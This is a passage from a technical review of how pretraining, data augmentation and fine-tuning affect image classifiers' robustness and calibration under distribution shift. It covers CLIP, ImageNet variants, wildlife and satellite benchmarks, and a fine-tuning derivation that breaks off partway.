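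Extra epochs therefore raise both accuracies, and stopping early lowers both. If a pretrained network lies well above such a line, changing the training length will not make a from-scratch network match it. If the pretrained network lies on the line, the objection stands, since a from-scratch network with the same ordinary accuracy should be just as robust. Miller and colleagues found examples of both when they fine-tuned ImageNet networks.

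| Task and shift | R² among from-scratch networks | Fine-tuned ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newer pictures | 0.997 | On the same line |
| Satellite images (FMoW), later years and worst region | 0.984 | On the same line |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), new camera locations | 0.536 | On a different line |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17), new hospital | No precise line | Still no precise line |

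Pretraining raised accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted data in the first three tasks. For CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, accuracy on shifted data was no higher than accuracy on ordinary data would predict. Only the pretrained wildlife networks clearly departed from the trend for networks trained from scratch, and that trend is loose for the wildlife task. Miller and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than the camera traps do, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

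On the tissue slides, networks trained from scratch that had 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Effective robustness means little when the baseline varies this much. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that the trend on it bends sharply at that network's ImageNet accuracy. Less accurate networks score near chance on ImageNet-A, while more accurate ones gain at least 8 points there for every point gained on ImageNet.

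A simple model explains both the line and the way pretraining can break it. Miller and colleagues consider two classes whose inputs form round clouds of width $\sigma$ around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the probit of the accuracy is $\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)$. The shift scales the centres by $\alpha$, moves them by $\beta_0$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and multiplies the width by $\gamma$. Substituting these values gives

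$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{unshifted}}) + \frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. In 100,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.003, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. But pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$. The weights can then point partly along the shift, which puts the classifier above the line.

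### Noise, blur and weather

The usual test of robustness to corruption is ImageNet-C. It consists of ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, or digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

Effective robustness is harder to measure on corrupted images than on new photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect linear fit between clean and corrupted accuracy for fog (R² of 0.990) but a poor one for Gaussian noise (0.44). When they gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that neighbouring pixels changed together as they do in pictures, the fit rose to 0.93. The trends were clearer on ImageNet-C. For ordinary pixel noise on small images, from-scratch networks with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in corrupted accuracy, so one has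 to compare a pretrained network with several of them before crediting pretraining.

Data augmentation, using methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment, is the main alternative to pretraining for improving accuracy on corrupted images. DeepAugment passes the training images through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights, which produces odd but recognizable pictures. Both methods make the training set more like distorted test images without adding outside photographs.

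Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which used an explicit robustness intervention, including such methods. The interventions worked against artificial distortions, but the benefit hardly carried over to new photographs. Across the networks with an intervention or extra data, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For robustness to adversarial attack, the correlation was −0.05.

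ImageNet-R contains about 30,000 paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues report values that allow a numerical comparison on this dataset.

| Training | Effective robustness on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Extra training data, best network | 29.1 points |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising, no extra data | 22.7 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, no extra data | 11.2 points |
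| AdvProp (adversarial images as augmentation), no extra data | 7.5 points |

At matched ordinary accuracy, the best network with extra data is much more robust than the best augmentation. The top row shows only the best such network, and others gained much less. AdvProp has the lowest effective robustness in the table, but its 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R is the highest of any network without extra data, so a user might well prefer it to the methods in the two rows above.

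These results don't settle whether augmentation or pretraining does better on ImageNet-C when accuracy on clean images is matched. Augmentation would probably do best on corruptions that can be imitated in advance, such as blur, and pretraining on shifts that are hard to imitate, such as cartoons. A fair test would fine-tune a pretrained network and train another from scratch with the same augmentation, then compare them on ImageNet-C at equal clean accuracy.

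Pretraining and augmentation can be used together. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared seven pretrained models and five training methods on five datasets. Ordinary training with augmentation was a very strong baseline as long as the pretrained model suited the task.

### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tried to explain why pretraining helps under some shifts and not others. They fitted lines to the accuracies of 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch and plotted 55 pretrained and fine-tuned networks against them. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains about 50,000 sketches of ImageNet classes, some pretrained networks were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, none was more than 1.80 points above it, although the largest had a billion parameters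 and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Taori and colleagues had found similar results with older networks. Their best gain on ImageNet-V2 was 2.1 points, and a ResNet trained on JFT's 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

The proposed explanation starts from a theorem about logistic regression. The classifier has one weight per input feature, and training minimizes

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i\, w^\top x_i}\bigr)$$

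where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Suppose that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $W$ of all possible inputs, for instance because every photograph was taken by day and none varies in the features that distinguish night. Suppose also that the loss has a minimum, which rules out perfectly separable classes, where the weights would grow for ever. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

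$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term lies inside $W$ and depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$.

The proof rests on the form of the gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_i \frac{y_i\, x_i}{1 + e^{\,y_i w^\top x_i}}$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every update lies in $W$ and doesn't change the component of the weights orthogonal to $W$. The loss doesn't depend on that component, because its product with every training input is zero. Inside $W$ the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

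A cat-and-dog classifier with two features is enough to show the consequences. The first feature is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors, and the second is 0 by day and −1 at night. The classifier predicts "dog" when its score is positive. All the training photographs were taken by day, half of them outdoors. Dogs appear in 80% of the outdoor photographs and cats in 80% of the indoor ones.

The loss is lowest when the classifier gives an outdoor photograph an 80% probability of showing a dog, which requires a first weight of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. The second weight never changes, because the second feature is always 0. Weights that start at random values of (0.3, 2) therefore end at (1.39, 2). If pretraining has taught the classifier that neither the setting nor the time of day matters, the weights start at (0, 0) and end at (1.39, 0).

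| Test photographs | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| By day, animals in their usual settings | 80% | 80% |
| At night, animals in their usual settings | 50% | 80% |
| By day, 80% of dogs indoors and 80% of cats outdoors | 20% | 20% |

At night, the randomly initialized classifier gives an outdoor photograph a score of 1.39 − 2 = −0.61 and an indoor one −3.39. Both scores are negative, so it labels every animal a cat. The pretrained classifier is unaffected. When the animals swap locations, both classifiers are wrong 80% of the time. Pretraining had set the first weight to the harmless value of 0, but training on biased data changed it. Pretraining does not guarantee an advantage at night, because any random initialization with a second weight between −1.39 and 1.39 would have done as well.

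Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this: pretraining can help a classifier extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the training set, but it does not correct biases in that set. The theorem supports this rule only indirectly. An image can lie within $W$ and still be unlike anything in the training set, such as one with a first feature of 10 in the example. Under the theorem, pretraining has no influence on how the classifier handles such an image, whereas under the rule it could help. Deep networks also learn their features during fine-tuning, and real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so weights for directions with very little variation would still change, but slowly. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the rule holds for image classifiers.

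### Tints, flips and sketches

For a controlled test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create four shifts. In two of them, the test data contain nothing new relative to the training data. In the first, half of the training images have a tint specific to their class and the other half have a random tint, while all the test images have random tints. The class-specific tint is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the second, 500 classes are rare in training and common in testing. In the other two shifts, models train on ordinary images and are tested on either tinted or upside-down ones, which are new to them.

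Researchers trained a ViT from scratch for 100 epochs and used its results between epochs 50 and 85 to fit a baseline line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. They then fully fine-tuned two pretrained networks, a CLIP encoder and the AugReg ViT, choosing the learning rates that gave the best ordinary accuracy. The fine-tuned networks had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tints and the flips, but almost none to the spurious tints or the change in class frequencies. The contrast between the two tint tests is clean because the tints were similar. The weak point is the baseline, which comes from a single network at different stages of training. If the fine-tuned networks were more accurate than any of those checkpoints, their effective robustness depends on extrapolating the line beyond the data.

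Natural shifts mix new and familiar content, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three shifted datasets by how much each image resembles ImageNet. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones and calibrated it by temperature scaling. Its output gives the ratio of the two probability densities at an image $x$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ref}\mid x)}{P(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{ref})}$$

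They counted an image as unlike ImageNet if the ratio was below 0.2.

| Dataset | Images like ImageNet | Images unlike ImageNet | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either part |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small on the first part, large on the second |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small on the first part, large on the second |

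Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted the unfamiliar images so that both parts were equally hard for networks trained from scratch, in case the unfamiliar images were just harder and left more room for improvement. Pretraining's advantage on the unfamiliar sketches and renditions shrank but remained substantial. The 162 familiar sketches are still a small sample, and CLIP-style pretraining on web images probably included many sketches, so "unfamiliar" here means only unfamiliar to ImageNet.

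ImageNet-V2 fits the scheme less well. The method put four-fifths of its images in the "unlike" group, yet pretraining hardly helped on them. People have trouble telling the two groups apart, so the fine-tuned CLIP model may have picked up on minor traces of how the images were collected. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from harder examples rather than unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but it means their measure of novelty cannot by itself predict where pretraining will help.

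### Satellite images and hair colour

If pretraining and de-biasing address different failures, their benefits should add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the FMoW satellite images. Training images date from 2002 to 2012 and test images from 2016 and 2017, and the score is the accuracy in the region where the classifier is least accurate. To score well, a classifier must therefore handle images from later years and perform well in every region, including those with few training images.

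The pretrained model was a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50. The de-biasing method was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a trained network, giving each region equal total weight. Each method had some effective robustness relative to the line fit to 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and the combination had the most. The two methods corrected mostly different test images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

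This supports the idea that the benefits are separate, but the images used to retrain the last layer came from a validation set outside the training distribution, so reweighting may have supplied some information about the shift as well as removing bias. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with spurious tints and black padding, where every test image posed both problems, the sets of images that each method corrected overlapped more. Combining the methods gave the highest accuracy under shift there, but not the highest effective robustness.

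The other experiment tested hair colour classification on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Blond hair appears on 24% of the women but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can do well on average by treating men as not blond. Classifiers are therefore usually scored by their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, typically blond men. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on the whole dataset had very little effective robustness relative to networks trained from scratch, as the rule predicts.

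Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a training set of 64 images. They took 32 portraits of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes to the hair, so that only hair colour separated the classes. After fine-tuning on this set, the CLIP classifier had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. It also did better on men than expected from the trend for networks trained from scratch, although the fine-tuning set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy. An unedited set of women balanced by hair colour also worked, but less well.

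Part of this robustness may also come from how little fine-tuning changed CLIP. The model began as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do the task to some extent. With 64 images in a batch and 16 epochs, fine-tuning apparently consisted of 16 updates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that light tuning from a zero-shot start left considerable effective robustness even to spurious tints, though at lower overall accuracy. The figure of 64 images understates the effort, since they chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets.

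### Does pretraining help against bias after all?

Some earlier results seem to contradict the rule. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image by attributes, such as shape and colour, and vary how the attributes occur in training:

- Under spurious correlation, nearly every heart might be red and every ellipse blue, with only a few examples of other combinations.
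- Under low-data drift, only a handful of red shapes appear in training, but red is as common as any other colour in the test.
- Under unseen data shift, no red shapes appear in training at all.

The rule suggests that pretraining should help mainly in the last case, but ImageNet pretraining also consistently improved on the baseline ResNet under spurious correlation and was the most consistent method under low-data drift.

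Part of the conflict comes from how improvement is measured. Wiles and colleagues report the percentage change in performance over a baseline ResNet, which includes any gain that accompanies higher ordinary accuracy. A network can improve in this way while staying on the line, as the pretrained satellite networks of Miller and colleagues did.

In both settings, the training set contained some images that broke the pattern, and baseline training sampled them more often to compensate. This weakens the correlation, but the network must still generalize from a few rare images, such as red ellipses, and good features should make that easier. The best method under spurious correlation is consistent with this explanation. It used CycleGAN, an image-translation model, to change one attribute of a training image and keep the others, which produced more images with the rare combinations.

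Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same effect in their own experiment. When 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, instead of 50%, pretraining provided some effective robustness. They suggest that random tints had become so rare that classifying images with them was close to extrapolation. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the rule as a guide, because almost any gain under a strong bias can be called extrapolation after the fact unless someone specifies beforehand how rare an example must be to count as new.

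Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) test this more directly in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary classifier can rely on whatever feature separates the classes most easily, whereas a generative classifier models what the images of each class look like, so it has to represent hair as well as gender. For images, they used a diffusion model. They add noise to the test image, have the model remove it assuming each class in turn, and choose the class with the smallest error. The table gives their CelebA results for networks trained from scratch.

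| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 91.2% | 69.4% |

In a preliminary comparison, they also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA, a biased dataset. Pretraining helped, but it left most of the gap to the generative classifier, which had a different training objective and used none of the ResNet's 1.2 million extra labelled images. Sampling blond and non-blond people at equal rates raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and took almost no extra effort.

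The generative classifier also shows that a model trained from scratch can rise above the from-scratch line. On CelebA it had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy, a gain that longer training does not produce. It isn't yet a practical substitute, because classifying one CelebA portrait takes 200 passes through a 395-million-parameter network.

The other half of the rule, that pretraining helps with extrapolation, also has exceptions. The FMoW test images come from later years than the training images, but the ImageNet networks of Miller and colleagues stayed on the line, while the CLIP network of Cohen-Wang and colleagues rose above it. The two studies differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is unclear what caused the difference. Pretraining can even make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and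 colleagues in which networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were highly sensitive to tennis balls in the images. Tennis balls are an ImageNet class but not a CIFAR-10 class, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch largely ignored them.

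## How the pretraining data shape the gain

The benefits of pretraining, like the sensitivity to tennis balls, must come from its data, but which property of the data produces them is less obvious. A pretraining set may help because it is large or varied, because it resembles the target data, or because it contains images like those in the shifted test. If the last explanation is right, some robustness results mean less than they seem to, because a test on sketches doesn't measure robustness to a shift if the network was pretrained on millions of sketches.

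### Leaving out the related classes

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether their gains on CIFAR-10 depended on ImageNet images of the same kinds of objects. They removed 153 related classes, many of them dog breeds, pretrained on the other 847, and fine-tuned as before.

When relevant images were removed from the pretraining data, accuracy on adversarial images fell by 1.04 points in a quick check with the smaller 40-2 network. With unequal classes, the error rate rose by 2.1 points. This is a sizeable increase on an error of 7 to 8%, but pretraining had lowered the error by 9 to 16 points, so most of the gain remained. With wrong labels, the area under the error curve improved from 15.9 to 14.5. Removing relevant images should not help, so this improvement is probably chance, and differences of a point or two in the other tests may also be partly chance.

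These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the pretrained networks did better only because they had already seen nearly 200,000 extra pictures of cats, dogs, trucks and the like. Similarity to the target data may still matter, because at least 247 of ImageNet's roughly 400 animal classes remained, and features for recognizing other mammals may also help with cats and dogs. The removal also took away only about 15% of the images, so it barely tested whether the amount of pretraining data matters.

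Hendrycks and colleagues report no such control for calibration on CIFAR. Their Tiny ImageNet result comes closest, where pretraining on data that excluded the 200 target classes halved the calibration error.

They also replaced ImageNet with Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. Lower is better in every column.

| Pretraining data | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Error area with wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Error area with wrong labels, CIFAR-100 |
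|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 28.7 | 55.4 |
| Places365 | 3.1 | 19.3 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 2.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 |

Pretraining on Places365 improves calibration practically as much as pretraining on ImageNet, so the calibration gain does not depend on pretraining with pictures of single objects. The gain in tolerance of wrong labels depends more on the dataset. Places365 provides about three-quarters of ImageNet's gain on CIFAR-10 but little more than a third of it on CIFAR-100. Telling 100 classes apart takes finer features than telling ten apart, and learning to recognize scenes probably teaches fewer of them.

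### Amount, labels and variety

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied these properties one at a time. They chose iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, as the target because ImageNet pretraining had clearly moved networks off the from-scratch line there. They pretrained several convolutional architectures for 90 epochs on altered versions of ImageNet or of iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs labelled by species. They then fine-tuned each network for 12 epochs on about 130,000 iWildCam images and compared its performance at new and familiar camera locations. They measured performance by F1 averaged over species, which gives rare and common animals equal weight.

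| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images, down to 25,000 | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| Only 5,000 images | About the same as from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 5 | Lower still, but clearly above from scratch |
| ImageNet's object classes instead of its animal classes | About the same |
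| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No change |
| 4 subclasses in each broad class instead of 12 | No change |

The amount of pretraining data mattered most, followed by how detailed the labels were. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, was still enough for a clear gain.

The similarity of the pretraining data to the target task hardly affected robustness. Networks pretrained only on objects were as robust as networks pretrained only on animals, although the task was to identify animals. Animal pretraining gave slightly higher F1 scores, so it improved general performance but not robustness. Animals in the background of the object pictures are unlikely to explain the equal robustness, since only 1.1% of a carefully relabelled sample of ImageNet images had labels from both groups. Pretraining on iNaturalist also did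 no better than pretraining on an equally large set of ImageNet images.

The pretraining pictures have to look fairly natural. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals made the networks somewhat more robust than training from scratch, but much less robust than pretraining on photographs. A set of 150,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, worked as well as 150,000 photographs, but 1.2 million generated pictures worked slightly less well than the same number of photographs. Stable Diffusion had learned from a huge collection of web images, so this does not show that real pictures are unnecessary.

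Variety may well matter below some minimum and make little difference above it. This could explain why Ramanujan and colleagues found no effect from variety, while Su and colleagues shrank the calibration gap by adding subtypes. Su and colleagues went from one subtype per category to four, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues compared four subclasses with eight and twelve. The experiments also varied different data, the target data in Su and colleagues' case and the pretraining data in Ramanujan and colleagues'. Ramanujan and colleagues note that their result would not hold for a dataset that repeated a single image.

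More data also stops helping at some point. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP encoders pretrained on 15 million or 400 million images, and these networks lay on the same line as those pretrained on ImageNet, so the extra data did not make them more robust on this task at a given level of ordinary performance.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one shift, on which even the from-scratch networks follow only a loose trend. On DomainNet, ImageNet pretraining left networks on the from-scratch line for most pairs of styles. The main exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. Merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed almost all of the advantage there, but reduced it only slightly on the wildlife photographs. How much detailed labels matter therefore depends on the shift, and the same could be true of the other properties.

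### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from its results on shifted versions of ImageNet. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while zero-shot CLIP loses about 6. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found almost no advantage for pretrained networks on ImageNet-V2, but they tested networks that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, training with captions, testing with text prompts, and the contrastive loss.

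To isolate the effect of the captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they traced 463,622 ImageNet images back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that their owners had written. They then trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels of the same images. The caption network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label network 48.7%. When accuracy under shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both networks lay on roughly the same line for most of the shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

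The second experiment used the same kind of data as CLIP but removed nearly all the language. The data came from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained with SimCLR on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

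| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the images matter, and that the captions help only by making it possible to train on millions of unlabelled images. The remaining experiments supported this. Changing the prompts affected CLIP's effective robustness only as much as mixing its answers with random guesses would, and contrastive training on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness.

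Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size based on earlier work by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who found that training on random subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Those networks learned the task itself from the reduced data. In the wildlife photograph experiment, which found that the amount of data matters most, the reduced data only supplied the starting weights, and a network pretrained on 5,000 images starts fine-tuning with features that are probably little better than random ones. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the findings. For CLIP itself, Ramanujan and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch did not differ significantly between models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million web images.

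The remaining factor is the kind of images in the pretraining data. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity separately. A web collection might help because its photographs show objects in more settings, or because it contains drawings and paintings like those in the tests.

### Near-duplicates and sketches in web data

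Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch, whereas the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. So the sketches are a much smaller shift for a network trained on LAION than for one trained on ImageNet.

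CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training data. Resemblance here is the cosine similarity between a CLIP encoder's vectors for two images. Accuracy was 35% on sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data. This doesn't prove that the similar images raised accuracy, because things people often draw may also be easier to recognize.

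The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started from a version of LAION with duplicates removed, which had about 200 million images. For each test image $t$, they found the closest picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer still. An image $x$ stayed only if

$$s(t,x) \le \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x') \quad \text{for every test image } t$$

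Removing training images that are highly similar to a test set makes that test set about as unfamiliar to CLIP as it is to a network trained on ImageNet. Pruning for six ImageNet test sets together removed about 12 million images, or 6% of the training data. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images could not explain most of its performance.

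Removing far more of the similar images hurt accuracy badly. Deleting the 50 to 150 million pictures most similar to a test set lowered accuracy much faster than random deletion did, while deleting the 100 million least similar pictures made almost no difference. CLIP therefore needs the broader part of the dataset around the closest matches, but not the closest matches themselves.

The 2023 method has a gap because it deletes particular images rather than a whole style. Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The method deletes every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that, probably including other violin sketches. But a sketch of a dragon may not be similar enough to any test image to be deleted, so the network can still learn from it how line drawings represent things.

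Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the style itself. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, mainly by whether a picture kept the fine texture of real things. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the entire collection, and set the thresholds so that, on held-out data, 98% of the pictures assigned to each group belonged there. The table gives the shares classified as renditions at these strict thresholds, so the true shares are probably higher.

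| Training set | Images | Clear renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% |
| LAION without duplicates | 199.7 million | 7.9% |
| The same after the 2023 pruning | 187.5 million | 6.4% |

The 2023 pruning left about 12 million clear renditions out of 16 million, so CLIP could still have learned the style of the test images from them.

The strict classifier also picked out 57 million natural images, and the researchers trained CLIP on these alone. It did significantly worse on renditions than CLIP normally does. The researchers conclude that seeing renditions in training explains a significant portion of CLIP's success with them, and that web-scale data give only an "illusion" of generalizing to new styles. Training on natural images still carried over to renditions to some degree, so overlap does not explain all of CLIP's success.

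The natural set was smaller than the full collection, but size probably does not explain the lower robustness, because CLIP had gained about as much effective robustness from 10 million web images as from 100 million. Sorting is a more likely source of error. At 98% precision, about a million of the 57 million images may not be natural, and any renditions among them would make the measured effect of overlap too small.

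The test sets need sorting too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of the images in several test sets, including ImageNet-R, belonged to the opposite group, so they removed these images before testing. Otherwise, a network that recognizes only photographs would classify some images correctly on a test of renditions.

CLIP's results on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore a poor guide to its performance under shifts that are rare on the web, such as a new staining protocol for tissue slides. The same caution applies to results on the sketches that Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted as extrapolation. Web pretraining is no less useful for classifying sketches.

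Instead of cleaning the training data, one can test on images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (2025) does this with distortions that are rare online. Such a test can again expose web-trained networks to a real distribution shift, but results for the older networks that Taori and colleagues collected suggest that robustness to artificial distortions poorly predicts robustness on new photographs.

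### Satellite pretraining for satellite images

For classifying satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more robust to shift than encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, even though their pretraining data were closer to the target. They compared eight satellite encoders with seven photograph encoders, all frozen and with a linear probe on top. On clean images, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had an average ECE below 0.04. Under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, the satellite encoders were slightly less accurate on average, though the difference varied by dataset.

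Lehmann and colleagues also cite *EarthShift* (2026), a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date. *EarthShift* likewise found that networks pretrained on satellite data were no more robust than those pretrained on ImageNet.

Calibration did differ. The table gives the ECE averaged over four classification tasks, with each corruption at the middle of its five severities.

| Frozen features | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
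|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Random filters | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The satellite encoders had higher average calibration error than the photograph encoders for every corruption at every severity, and the error was overconfidence. Many satellite pretraining sets exclude cloudy images, but that cannot fully explain the difference, which was just as clear with blur and noise. The difference also did not come from the extra colour bands that some encoders received, because on the two tasks where every encoder had the same three-colour input, the ECE under cloud was still 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group.

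Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the features of satellite encoders change too little when an image is corrupted. The probe then receives almost the same input and remains confident, even though the features have lost the information it needs. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the features is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 under corruption and the photograph encoders 0.61. About 14% of the satellite group's predictions were wrong and highly confident on images whose features had moved more than usual, compared with 6% for the photograph group. But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and made the fewest such errors, so stability alone does not produce overconfidence.

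The calibration difference may come from architecture, size or training recipe rather than the pretraining images, since the two groups of encoders differ in all of these. Recipes for photographs often blur the training images and alter their colours, whereas many satellite encoders are trained to fill in hidden patches of images that are altered little besides cropping and flipping. The photograph encoders may therefore have already been trained on something like the test corruptions.

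The two most closely matched encoders in the study were both pretrained with DINOv3, one on satellite images and the other on photographs. The satellite encoder had the higher ECE under both cloud (0.33 vs. 0.26) and sensor noise (0.71 vs. 0.28). The two still differ in architecture, because one is a transformer and the other is convolutional. Lehmann and colleagues also kept every encoder frozen, so the difference might shrink or disappear if the encoders were fine-tuned.

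## What fine-tuning keeps and what it erases

A frozen encoder keeps everything it learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning can change any of it. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the target task, but it can make the network worse on images that it could handle after pretraining and that the target data doesn't cover.

### Feature distortion in a two-layer network

In the logistic regression theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gradient descent never changes the initial weights in directions that the training data lack, so whatever pretraining put there survives. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that this protection fails once there is a second layer. Their network computes

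$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

where the pretrained matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ features and $v$ is the new final layer. Training minimizes the squared error $L$ on inputs $X$, one per row, with correct outputs $Y$. The gradient for the pretrained layer is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, and no update changes the features $Bu$. In directions that the training data cover, the features keep changing until the error is gone. The final layer changes at the same time, and it acts on both the changed and the unchanged features.

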